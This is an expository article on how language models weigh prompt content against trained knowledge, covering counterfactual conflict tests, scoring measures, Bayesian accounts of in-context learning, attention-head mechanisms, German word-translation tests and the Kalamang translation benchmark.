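# Can a prompt override what a language model learned in training? Word translation and counterfactual prompts as tests

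## What a model knows from training and what it takes from the prompt

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A token is a unit of text, often a short word or part of one. To write an answer, the model selects a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that govern this computation, so that its predictions better fit a very large collection of text. After "The capital of Hungary is", a trained model will normally put most of the probability on "Budapest".

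When a prompt doesn't contain the answer to a question, a language model has to draw on its parametric knowledge, which *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) defines as the knowledge that a model acquires in training and encodes in its weights. A model can also take an answer from the prompt, the text that someone gives it. If someone pastes in a report of last night's match and asks who won, the answer comes from the report. The two sources can disagree, and *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) points out that people sometimes want the model to follow the prompt and sometimes don't. A correction to an outdated fact should change the model's answer, but a false sentence that an attacker has planted in the prompt should not.

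A prompt can supply a whole task as well as a single fact. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed that GPT-3 could pick up tasks from text alone, with no change to its weights. This ability is now known as in-context learning. An instruction states the task, as in "Translate this English word into German: dog." A demonstration is a worked example. The prompt "cat -> Katze; owl -> Eule; dog ->" contains two demonstrations, and the expected continuation is "Hund". The terms zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot refer to the number of demonstrations. The paper's terms are deliberately neutral on whether a model learns a new task from such a prompt or recognises one it encountered in training.

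A model's response to a prompt also depends on what sort of model it is. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token. Given "What is the capital of Poland?", it may well continue with another quiz question, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training, the later stage that makes a model follow instructions and hold a conversation, produces one that answers "Warsaw". In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) told models that a coin lands on heads a stated percentage of the time, then measured the probabilities they gave for the next flip. Base models largely ignored the statement and gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 percent whatever the stated figure. Post-trained models did somewhat better, mainly when the figure was 0 or 100. But a run of earlier flips in the prompt shifted the predictions of both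 kinds of model. So a base model that fails to act on an instruction may still respond to demonstrations of the same thing.

### Combination tests and conflict tests

*Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of task. In one, the model combines a pattern in the prompt with associations it learned in training, and in the other, the prompt has to override those associations. Word translation is the first kind. The demonstrations show that the output should be German, but "Hund" (dog) appears nowhere in the prompt and has to come from the weights, so a correct translation shows that both contributed.

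Translating English words into German cannot test override, in which a model gives the prompt's answer despite having learned a different one, because nothing in the prompt conflicts with the learned translation of "dog" as "Hund". A model that always followed its training when the two conflicted could still score 100 percent. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, since the model may have missed the pattern in the prompt or may not have learned the German word.

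In a conflict test, the prompt and the model's training supply different answers. Only such a conflict can show whether the prompt overrides training. Yu and colleagues used a minimal example, "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". London is the in-context answer and Warsaw is the memorized answer. Neither is simply correct, because the prompt contains no instruction on whether to accept its first sentence. Yu and colleagues therefore treat the task as ambiguous. Prompts that state or suppose something contrary to fact are called counterfactual prompts. They include the capital swap of Niu and colleagues, in which two countries exchange capitals.

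### Three outcomes and a control

In a conflict test, a model can give the in-context answer, the memorized answer or neither. Yu and colleagues found that their models gave either the in-context or the memorized capital at least 80 percent of the time, so up to a fifth of the answers were neither. *Task Matters* (2025) puts answers that match neither source in a separate category.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B with extracts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. The test used questions that the model had answered correctly without an extract, and added an extract containing a false answer. The model stayed correct on about 12 percent of these questions, gave a wrong answer on about 20 percent, and gave no answer on the remaining two thirds. The prompt therefore dislodged the memorized answer nearly nine times in ten, but the model gave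 the extract's false answer at most one time in five. A single "override rate" would hide the gap between those two figures.

Every conflict test needs evidence that the model knows the fact when nothing in the prompt contradicts it. Without that evidence, an answer that follows the prompt, such as "London", may show only that the model had no memorized answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) reports an example of this problem. Some small models almost never gave a book's true author when the prompt named a false one. This doesn't show that the prompt overrode what they had learned, because the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models (a family of open models in many sizes) up to 2.8 billion parameters named the right author 0 percent of the time when asked about the same books without any false statement. For capitals and official languages, models from about 1.4 billion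 parameters upward recalled at least 85 percent of the facts, so their answers under conflict do reflect competition between the memorized answer and the prompt.

The control for what a model already knows has to be applied to each fact separately, because an average doesn't show how often the prompt overrode that knowledge. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model knows 60 of 100 facts and gives the in-context answer to 50 of the 100 conflict prompts. The prompt overrode only 10 of the 60 known facts if those 50 answers include all 40 facts the model doesn't know, but it overrode 50 of the 60 if the model knew the fact in every case.

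Pham Van and Tran build this into their design. Each question comes with four versions of its extract: correct, missing the needed fact, false, or containing both the true and the false fact. The model's answer without an extract serves as the fixed record of what it learned in training. Without an extract, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a recent open model, answered 43.4 percent of questions correctly and 44.6 percent incorrectly, so an experimenter who assumed it had learned the answers would have been wrong on more than half of the questions.

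Whether a model "knows" a fact also depends on how one asks, and knowledge comes in degrees. The small models that never named the right author still ranked the true author above a random alternative at least half the time, although guessing would also achieve half, so this lower bound alone proves little. Ideally, the control would also use the same wording as the conflict prompt, because wording can strongly affect which answer the model gives. *Memory vs. Context?* reports this effect, but its control is a bare sentence for the model to complete, while its main conflict prompt is a question.

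### From scores to probabilities

The usual measure of which source is ahead is a difference of logarithms:

log P(in-context answer | prompt) − log P(memorized answer | prompt)

A positive value means the prompt's answer is more probable, and a negative value means the memorised answer is. Suppose that, for the Poland prompt, the model's last layer gives "London" a score, or logit, of 5 and "Warsaw" a logit of 3. To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each one and divides each result by the total over all candidates. e⁵ is about 148 and e³ is about 20, so if these were the only two candidates, London would have a probability of 148/168, or 0.88, and Warsaw 0.12. The difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is 2, the same as the difference between the logits.

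If all the other tokens in the vocabulary together have as much weight as these two, the two probabilities fall to 0.44 and 0.06, but the measure is still 2. This is convenient for comparing the two answers, but the measure can't show when a model would give neither. Fouilhé and colleagues compared it with a count of what the models actually wrote. The two methods agreed closely on how often the memorized answer won (a correlation of about 0.98) and less well on the in-context answer (about 0.73), mainly because the written text sometimes contained a third answer. When a name spans several tokens, their probabilities are multiplied, so a long name can start at a disadvantage unrelated to what the model knows.

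Many studies instead report accuracy, the share of prompts on which the target answer ranks first. Accuracy changes only when that answer takes or loses first place. Suppose that adding demonstrations moves the measure on one prompt from −4 to −2, then to −0.5 and +0.5. If we consider only the two answers, the probability of the in-context one rises from 2 percent to 12, 38 and 62 percent, while accuracy on that prompt stays at 0 until the last step, when it becomes 1.

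Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like an ability that appears suddenly in larger models. If a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability roughly p⁵, so a steady rise in p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 lifts accuracy from 3 to 17 to 59 percent. They found that more than 92 percent of the sudden abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores.

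Some jumps remain even when performance is measured by log probability. Niu and colleagues tracked how well the largest Pythia model copied sequences during training and saw an abrupt improvement between steps 512 and 1,000 on both measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) also reports tipping points that remain under continuous scores. A sudden rise in accuracy is therefore a reason to check the probabilities, since the underlying change may be either gradual or abrupt.

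The difference in scores can also be traced to individual parts of a model. A transformer, the design behind current language models, processes a prompt in layers. It keeps a vector at each token position, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. The model computes its final scores from the sum. Attention heads are the components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the prompt and A appears again, it copies B. In the Poland prompt, such a head can copy "London" from the first sentence while other heads extract "Warsaw" from the word "Poland". Because the contributions add up, Yu and colleagues could calculate how much each head raised one city's score relative to the other's.

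Training affects even a model's ability to copy from its prompt. Niu and colleagues tested copying on patterns of random tokens, which are very unlikely to appear in any training text. Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters completed the patterns with 93 percent accuracy or better when the tokens were common words, but accuracy fell as the tokens became rarer.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

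In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed an account that applies both when the prompt and training combine and when they conflict. On their view, documents have hidden concepts that shape what comes next. For instance, a page of short biographies tends to run from name to nationality to occupation. To predict such a page well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "Polish", which fits the pattern of nationalities in the examples.

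In Bayesian terms the model begins with a prior, which reflects how common each concept was in training, and the prompt is evidence that shifts it. The prediction is an average over concepts, each weighted by its probability given the prompt. For two rival readings of a prompt, A and B, Bayes' rule takes a simple form:

log odds of A over B after the prompt = log odds before it + log [P(prompt | A) / P(prompt | B)]

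Suppose training favours the ordinary reading of a prompt over an unusual one by 100 to 1, and each demonstration is three times as probable under the unusual reading. Four independent demonstrations multiply the odds of the unusual reading by 81, just short of the 100 needed to draw level. A fifth brings the factor to 243, making the unusual reading more probable. Each demonstration raises the log odds by the same 1.1, but the top answer changes only at the fifth. Xie and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified kind of training text. The weight of the wrong concepts shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, provided that the examples do more to distinguish the concepts than the prompt's unnatural format does to obscure them.

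For a combination test, the account predicts that a few demonstrations should suffice if training made the task familiar, because the prompt only has to identify the task. For a conflict test, it predicts that the in-context answer should override a learned fact more easily when the fact was rare in training, and when the evidence in the prompt is longer or repeated. It also implies that no number of examples can make a model adopt an interpretation with zero prior probability. Xie and colleagues saw something like this in small transformers trained on artificial text built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, up to 64, but the models failed on prompts built from five concepts absent from training.

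The prior concerns kinds of text, not the degree of belief that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. The web is full of fiction, thought experiments and comprehension exercises in which the right continuation agrees with the passage, whether or not the passage is true. A model that answers "London" may have treated the prompt as one of these texts, while its stored association between Poland and Warsaw stays as strong as before.

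Coin flips can test how closely real models follow Bayes' rule, because we can calculate the correct answer. Gupta and colleagues found that every model they tested was initially biased towards heads. Flips in the prompt then shifted the predictions roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and most of the remaining error came from the initial bias. Three flips improved the predictions a good deal, but even a hundred did not make them fully match the correct answer. The best fit to the predictions also gave older flips less weight than recent ones, whereas the standard rule for a fixed coin weights all flips equally.

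Xie and colleagues also found that rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percent, although Bayes' rule gives the same answer for independent examples in any order. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites further work that found that language models violate a mathematical condition of Bayesian prediction.

The Bayesian account probably holds up only in the modest form given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), in which a model never explicitly runs Bayes' rule but approximates the output the rule would give for its training text. In this form, the account is better at predicting which changes to a prompt will help the in-context answer than how much they will help.

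## Word translation from a few example pairs

Niu and colleagues designed a translation test that uses basic German vocabulary. After demonstrations such as "cat -> Katze; owl -> Eule;", the prompt ends with "dog ->", and the model succeeds if it gives "Hund" a higher probability than any other token. Today's leading models would do this easily. But small models learn to do it during training, so researchers can track how they come to combine a pattern in the prompt with associations in the weights.

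The example pairs show that the task is translation, whereas pairs like "cat -> kitten; owl -> owlet" would show that the task is to name the young animal. They also establish the target language and the answer format, a single capitalised noun.

The model uses parametric knowledge to interpret the demonstrations as well as to supply the word "Hund". It can recognise "cat -> Katze" as a translation only if it already associates the two words. A model with no German could learn little more from the demonstrations than that a capitalised string follows the arrow. For a model that knows some German, one or two pairs should be enough to identify the task, because "Katze" rarely follows "cat" outside translations.

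### Companion tasks with random tokens

Translation is one of six tasks in the suite. The others are the capital swap and four tasks built from random tokens, in which the model has to work out the answer from the prompt alone.

In literal copying, the prompt contains a random sequence, a target token, some filler, and then the same sequence again. After "Category 40 ids node struction Yolk yes Category 40 ids node", the correct continuation is "struction". A harder version inserts different random tokens into each occurrence of the sequence, so the two no longer match exactly.

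The word-position task uses the same arrow format as the translation prompts. Given "40 ids node -> ids; Tim crane yes -> crane; total mark Yolk ->", the correct answer is the second word, "mark". In the word-content task, certain tokens each have an arbitrary label. The model is given a list containing one of these tokens, often among distractors, and has to output that token's label.

Niu and colleagues measured accuracy on 1,000 examples of each task. They tested ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and also ran the random-token tasks on four Llama models. Pythia suits this work because its developers published checkpoints, which are copies of each model's weights from different points in training. They saved checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000.

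The table gives the accuracy of four Pythia models at the end of training, in percent.

| Task | 160M | 410M | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying after a ten-token pattern | 51.8 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Copying after a one-token pattern | 7.8 | 69.4 | 53.6 | 82.2 |
| Copying with ten random tokens inserted in the pattern | 8.7 | 45.2 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| Picking the last of four words | 16.2 | 62.6 | 89.3 | 90.1 |
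| Picking the second of four words | 2.8 | 12.8 | 18.4 | 22.4 |
| Labelling a list, no distractors | 55.2 | 97.5 | 96.4 | 99.4 |
| Labelling a list, ten distractors | 37.1 | 65.7 | 60.5 | 66.9 |

The larger models' high copying accuracy depends on the length of the pattern. With the filler held at ten tokens, the 2.8-billion-parameter model copied correctly 54 percent of the time after a one-token pattern, 88 percent after two tokens and 98 percent after five. The Bayesian account would predict roughly this result. In ordinary prose a word often recurs without the next word recurring too, so one repeated token is weak evidence that the text is repeating itself, while a run of five is much stronger.

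Post-training can weaken this tendency to copy. After a single repeated token and a 20-token filler, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B copied correctly 90 percent of the time, while the version trained to follow instructions did so only 31 percent of the time. With ten-token patterns, both versions were essentially perfect, so the post-trained model could still copy but needed more evidence that copying was the right continuation.

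The word-position results are more relevant to translation because both tasks require the model to infer a rule from pairs joined by arrows. Pythia-12B picked the last of four words correctly 90 percent of the time, but the second word only 22 percent of the time, no better than chance. With lists of 20 words, it picked a word in the middle correctly about 5 percent of the time, also the rate expected by chance. A model that copies almost perfectly can still fail to infer a very simple rule from demonstrations. Translation probably has an advantage here because bilingual word lists are a familiar kind of text, whereas few texts list random words and then repeat the second one.

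### How copying develops and where it weakens

Copying improved abruptly between steps 512 and 1,000, less than one percent of the way through training, and the improvement began with the more common tokens. Between steps 2,000 and 4,000, much of the difference between common and rare tokens disappeared, but not all of it.

The remaining difference is relevant to what kind of ability copying is. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that once induction heads have formed, a model will continue a pattern in which B follows A "regardless of what A and B are". If so, copying would work like a rule in a computer program, which applies in the same way to any symbols.

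To test this, Niu and colleagues needed to know how common each token was in training. Counting tokens in so much text takes a lot of computation, and Llama's developers haven't released their training text. The researchers therefore used each token's index in the model's vocabulary instead. The usual way to build a vocabulary starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most common sequences, so a low index generally means a common token. This is only an estimate, since developers often build the vocabulary from text other than the training text.

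They then made copying prompts from successive bands of 1,000 tokens. Accuracy fell as the token index rose, with a correlation of −0.76 for Pythia-12B and −0.70 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Every model large enough to copy scored at least 98.6 percent on common whole words, which was higher than its score on any of the bands. The Llama models followed the same trend, and their accuracy dropped sharply where a block of rare non-English tokens begins in the vocabulary.

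Longer training reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Across the Pythia models, the strength of the correlation fell from about 0.95 when copying first appeared to about 0.7 by step 20,000, and stayed near that level until the end of training. The gap between common and rare tokens was similar in models of different sizes. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorization but isn't the execution of a symbolic algorithm.

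That conclusion may be slightly too strong. Some tokens in a vocabulary hardly occur in the training text, so the model never learns a usable vector for them, and even a perfectly general copying mechanism would fail on them. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, avoided these undertrained tokens by shuffling the tokens of real documents instead of sampling from the vocabulary. Undertrained tokens probably don't explain the whole effect, though, because accuracy declined across the vocabulary, not only among the rarest tokens.

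Besides vocabulary, word frequency may make translation difficult. Pythia's training text is mainly English, so German nouns are relatively rare in it. A Pythia model may therefore handle "Katze" less reliably than "cat", even when it only has to recognise the word in a demonstration.

### Translation improves later and more slowly

Niu and colleagues plot translation accuracy over training for each model size. Accuracy keeps climbing well into the later stages of training, without the sharp rise between steps 512 and 1,000, and larger models reach higher levels. The capital swap also develops late, but with much larger fluctuations.

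To show that the improvement with size is predictable, they took each model's score at its best checkpoint and fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates performance to the number of parameters, N. They print it as:

performance ∼ −2.77 × 10⁻⁷ × N^0.6675

The printed formula cannot be right. N raised to a positive power grows with N, so the negative coefficient makes performance fall as models get larger, while the plot shows a steady improvement. Adding a constant would not reverse that. Dropping the minus sign makes performance rise with model size, but the values are still wrong. For the model with 6.9 billion parameters, N^0.6675 is about 3.7 million, which gives a performance of 1.02. For the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, performance is 1.48. If the score is a fraction, that is impossible, because it means translating 148 percent of the words correctly. If it is a percentage,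 the model would get only 1.5 percent right, far fewer than it could by copying the English word and capitalising it. The formula therefore can't be used to estimate accuracies, but the upward trend in the plot doesn't depend on it.

Even a correct power law could not hold for long, because an exponent of 0.6675 multiplies performance by about 1.6 each time the model doubles in size, and accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Using the best checkpoint also hides any decline later in training. A curve fitted to models that researchers have already tested describes those results but doesn't show that the ability is predictable. To show that, one would fit the curve to the smaller models and check its forecast for the largest.

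The contrast between sudden copying and gradual translation is real, but two features of the measurements exaggerate it. There are no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so copying might improve smoothly over that interval and still look like a jump. Translation accuracy is an average over many words. Suppose a model learns "Hund" abruptly at step 20,000, "Eule" at step 45,000 and "Geldschein" (banknote) at step 90,000. The average will rise gradually even though the model learned each word abruptly. Curves for individual words would show whether the model learns words this way or gradually strengthens every association.

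Translation may come late because the model needs most of its training to learn enough German, or because it knows the words fairly early but takes longer to use them when demonstrations call for them. Models can copy from the prompt long before translation levels off, which rules out a simple version of the second explanation, that they can't use the prompt at all until late in training. But the word-position task shows that inferring a rule is much harder than copying, so the delay could still come partly from difficulty inferring the pattern from the demonstrations.

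Wrong answers would help to distinguish a failure to recognise the task from a failure to retrieve the word. A model that answers "Katze" for "dog" has evidently recognised that it should produce a German noun but failed to retrieve the right one. If it answers "dog" or "puppy", it has probably missed the pattern. A separate vocabulary test, using an explicit instruction or full German sentences, would show whether the model had learned to associate "dog" with "Hund" at all.

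### Problems with the word list

To make the list, Niu and colleagues asked ChatGPT for 500 simple English nouns with their German translations, and cut them down to 200 by hand. They did the same for French, Spanish and Italian. The German version has a weakness as a test of combination, because 31 of the 200 German words are spelled the same as the English ones apart from the capital letter, including "Hand", "Sand", "Wind", "Butter", "Tiger" and "Restaurant".

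A model could get these right without knowing any German, by copying the English word and capitalising it as the demonstrations do. Doing this for every word would score 15.5 percent. A model that scores 50 percent on the full list, including all 31 of these words, has translated only 69 of the other 169, or 41 percent. The problem is worst early in training, when a low score might consist almost entirely of copied words. French has more than twenty such pairs, among them "table", "train" and "question", and a model can copy those without capitalising them.

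Pairs of this kind can also make the demonstrations ambiguous. For example, "bus -> Bus; hand -> Hand" fits both translation into German and capitalisation. But if two demonstrations are drawn at random from the list, both will be of this kind only about 2 percent of the time, so the ambiguity affects few prompts. The word that the model has to translate is a larger problem.

Other features of the list can make a model look worse than it is. The answer key has "Kaese" for "cheese", where Germans normally write "Käse". For "truck" it has "Laster", although "Lastwagen" is equally good, and for "nurse" it has "Pfleger", which usually refers to a man. If scoring requires an exact match, a model loses points for answers that a German teacher would accept.

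Niu and colleagues preferred single-token words and state that each task has exactly one correct answer token. But their list includes "Schreibtisch" (desk) and "Briefmarke" (stamp), which a tokenizer built mainly for English will probably split. If only the first piece counts, a model that begins its answer with "Sch" might get credit for desk, pig, sheep, snake, ship or shoe, because the German words for all of these start with those letters.

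These problems don't cast doubt on the basic result, because most of the German words differ from the English ones, so a model can't get them by copying. An exact accuracy figure would be more informative if the list excluded words spelled the same in both languages and the answer key accepted alternative translations.

### How demonstrations affect the computation

Experiments on models' internals give more direct evidence of how the prompt and parametric knowledge combine. In an early example, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd and colleagues ran models on many prompts that demonstrated the same task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They recorded the outputs of a small set of attention heads at the last token, averaged each head's output over the prompts, and added the averages to get a single vector for the task, which they called a function vector.

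They then added this vector to the residual stream while the model processed a new word without any demonstrations. The model often still gave the opposite of the new word. Because the vector is an average over prompts about many different words, it contains little information about any one answer. It mostly specifies the task, and the later layers have to produce the answer from the new word and the model's weights.

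In *Where Does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models?* (2024), Sia and colleagues tested how deep in the network a model needs access to its demonstrations. They gave models examples of translated sentences and a new sentence to translate, then blocked attention to the instruction and demonstrations from a chosen layer onward. Blocking it too early ruined the translation, but beyond a certain point it made little difference, because by then the model had encoded the task in its vectors for the new sentence. They called this the point of task recognition.

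In a model with 32 layers, they located it at about layer 14. A system that ignored the demonstrations after that layer could save about 45 percent of the computation on a prompt with five demonstrations. This fits well with function vectors, since in both cases the demonstrations have their effect in roughly the first half of the network and the remaining layers can work without them. But translating whole sentences is different from translating single nouns, so the layer may not be the same for "dog -> Hund".

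### Copying a word's meaning

An ordinary induction head can only copy tokens, so it can't produce "Hund" from these prompts. Feucht and colleagues found another kind of attention head that copies a word's meaning instead. They call these concept induction heads, and call the ordinary kind token induction heads.

To find these heads, Feucht and colleagues used words that consist of several tokens. For example, one model's vocabulary splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". They repeated a string of random tokens and placed such a word after the first copy, so that the model would predict it again after the second. Next they replaced the first copy and the word with unrelated tokens, which left the model nothing to repeat. In this altered prompt, they restored the original output of one attention head at a time, at the position just before the word should begin.

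They measured how much this raised the probability of "ax" one step later, after "w". A head that only copied the next token would help with "w" but not with "ax". If restoring a head made "ax" more likely, the head had probably passed on information about the whole word. They averaged this effect over 1,024 names and phrases to give each head a concept score. For the token score, they used strings of random tokens and measured the effect on the next token.

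The two scores picked out largely different heads. Token induction heads attended to the next token in the earlier copy, while concept induction heads tended to attend to the last token of the word, where a model usually represents the word's full meaning. Each head had only a small effect. Even the strongest concept head in Llama-2-7B raised the probability of the later token by only about 0.001 on average, ten times as much as the next strongest.

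Feucht and colleagues disabled the heads in groups to find out what they contribute together. This procedure, called ablation, replaced each head's output with its average output on ordinary documents. The test prompts listed ten words in another language and then their English translations, stopping just before the tenth. The researchers left out pairs that began with the same token, which removes the problem of shared spellings in Niu and colleagues' list. Similar prompts tested synonyms, antonyms or exact copies, and each task had 1,024 prompts.

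In Llama-2-7B, disabling the concept heads reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but had no effect on copying nonsense tokens. When the token heads were disabled instead, the model could no longer copy nonsense tokens but translated about as well as before. It could still copy ordinary English words with either set of heads disabled, since it could copy them by their tokens or by their meaning.

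Together, these two results are much stronger evidence than either ablation alone. If disabling the concept heads had damaged the model in general, nonsense copying should have gotten worse too. If translation were just the harder task, it should also have gotten worse when the token heads were disabled.

On longer passages, disabling token heads made the models lose the exact wording but keep the meaning. With 32 of these heads disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence that it would normally have repeated word for word. Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop in a more compact form that did the same thing.

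The evidence is weaker for the models and words that Niu and colleagues used. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling the token heads also damaged translation. Feucht and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the two kinds of head may not have fully separated because Pythia trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other models trained on at least 2 trillion. The separation was also less clear in Llama-2-7B for single-token words, which Niu and colleagues used where possible. Token heads may therefore matter more in their task than the Llama results alone suggest.

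### Separating the meaning from the language

In another experiment, Feucht and colleagues showed that a word's meaning and the choice of language can come from different heads. They gave Llama-2-7B two translation prompts, each with five demonstrations. One was for translating a Spanish word into Italian, and the other was for translating a Japanese word with a different meaning into Chinese. They then inserted the concept heads' outputs from the Spanish-Italian prompt into the model as it processed the Japanese-Chinese prompt.

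When the Spanish word meant "child", the model now answered with the Chinese word for "child". The inserted outputs had changed the meaning but not the language. The effect was strongest when Feucht and colleagues transferred the outputs of about 80 heads. The same outputs could evidently lead to an Italian or a Chinese word, so they represented something more general than either word's spelling.

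They repeated the procedure with the heads that produce function vectors, transferring the heads' outputs from a French-English prompt into a German-Russian one. The model then translated the German word into English instead of Russian, so the transferred outputs had changed the target language but not the concept.

For the prompt "cat -> Katze; owl -> Eule; dog ->", these results suggest that the example pairs affect the function-vector heads, which indicate that the answer should be in German, while concept heads pass on the meaning of "dog". Later layers then seem to use both signals to produce "Hund". This last step is the least clear, because the experiments changed its inputs without identifying which weights connect the concept of a dog to "Hund".

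The division is also less clear than the two examples suggest. Transferring the function-vector heads from the Spanish-Italian prompt to the Japanese-Chinese one did not make the model answer in Italian. The strongest concept head in each Llama model was also its strongest function-vector head, so some heads seem to serve both functions. Disabling the function-vector heads also harmed translation, as expected if translation depends on the target language as well as the meaning.

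The development of these heads may help explain why translation lags behind copying. In OLMo-2-7B, another open model with published checkpoints, some of the strongest concept heads scored highly on token copying early in training and only later copied whole concepts. The pattern was less clear in Pythia. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt reported that heads which produce function vectors also develop from induction heads during training. If translation depends on heads that start by copying tokens, a model would have to learn copying first, and could improve at translation only as those heads changed and it learned more German words.

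## Translating a language described only in the prompt

When a model translates "dog" into German as "Hund", the German word comes from its weights. To measure how well a model translates without learned vocabulary, researchers need a language that hardly appears in its training data, or one that nobody has written in before, so that the prompt has to supply both the vocabulary and the grammar. The model still relies on training to process the English explanations and concepts such as the plural, but training can't supply the foreign words. These tests don't measure whether a prompt can override training, because the model hasn't learned a competing translation.

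### The Kalamang benchmark

Kalamang is a language of Indonesian Papua with almost no presence on the web. In 2023 Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues built a benchmark around it called Machine Translation from One Book, which they presented at ICLR 2024. *Cartridges* (2025) lists the materials in the prompt: a grammar of Kalamang, a bilingual word list and 375 sentences with their English translations. The grammar is a 500-page description written for linguists rather than learners. The benchmark has 50 test sentences for translation from Kalamang to English and 50 for English to Kalamang.

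The usual score is chrF, which measures how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. It runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit, so a word with the wrong ending still earns most of its points.

For comparison, a linguist who didn't speak Kalamang translated the sentences using the same materials. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the linguist scored 57.0 when translating into Kalamang and the best of the original models scored 45.8. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which unlike those models could take in the whole book at once, scored 59.1 in 2024.

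A two-point lead over one person means little on so small a test. Shaw and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on Kalamang and estimated a standard deviation of about 3 points for its better scores. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, add that the test sentences are short and easy, and that the linguist may have learned from the sentences while working through them.

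*MiniMax-01* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company MiniMax, compares six models with and without the book. The table shows their chrF scores for translation into Kalamang.

| Model | No materials | Half the book | Whole book |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.9 | 54.3 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.2 | 53.6 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.8 | 53.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.2 | 49.5 | 53.3 |
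| Qwen-Long | 16.6 | 48.5 | 45.9 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 6.0 | 51.7 | 51.6 |

The prompt clearly supplies most of what the models need. But adding the second half of the book never changed a score by much more than 4 points, and it lowered two scores. On Meta's *Llama 4* page, the larger of two newer models also scored lower with the whole book (50.8) than with half of it (54.0). Researchers still use the benchmark, now often as a test of long prompts. *Cartridges++* (2026), for instance, uses a version with a single document of 138,435 tokens.

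### Example sentences or explanations

A grammar book contains many translated examples, and a model could learn from those while ignoring the explanations around them. To test this, Aycock and colleagues split the Kalamang book into its example sentences and word pairs, which made up 18 percent of the text, and its explanations, which made up the rest. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash and scored its translations with chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words and pairs of adjacent words.

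For translation into Kalamang, the model scored 11.0 with no materials, 22.6 with the book's explanations, 30.8 with its examples and 34.4 with the whole book. Adding word-by-word glosses to the examples raised their score to 33.7, almost matching the whole book. For translation into English, the examples did as well as the whole book. The best result from the book's own material was 38.9, with a prompt of under a thousand tokens containing only the example sentences closest to the words in the test sentence.

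Across all the prompts Aycock and colleagues tested, the translation score rose with the share of the test sentences' words that appeared in the prompt. They concluded that the explanations add no significant advantage beyond their extra vocabulary.

Other models give similar results. Shaw and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored 17.4 chrF on Kalamang with no materials, 44.7 with only the grammar, 56.7 with only sentence pairs and 58.2 with both. They also report that Hus and Anastasopoulos tried the method on 16 languages in 2024 and found that GPT-4 Turbo usually did better with a dictionary and sentence pairs than when the full book was added.

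These experiments show that explanations add little to a score when the prompt already contains examples, but not that models can't use explanations. Much of a chrF score depends on choosing the right words, while a grammar rule may change only a letter or two at the end of a word.

The same limit seems to apply to people. Shaw and colleagues had a trained linguist translate 102 sentences into Kanuri, a language of West and Central Africa, with a dictionary and a full reference grammar. The linguist scored 19.3 chrF, while GPT-4.1 scored 17.7 with the same materials and 19.2 with the dictionary and sentence pairs but no grammar. Since the linguist did about as well with the grammar as the model did without it, the low scores may be partly due to the metric or the grammar book.

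### Grammar rules in cipher languages

Researchers who test with a real language can't easily rule out that a model learned some of it in training. MiniMax found very little Kalamang in its own training data and suspects that its rivals' data contained more, which might explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 20.2 with no materials in the prompt.

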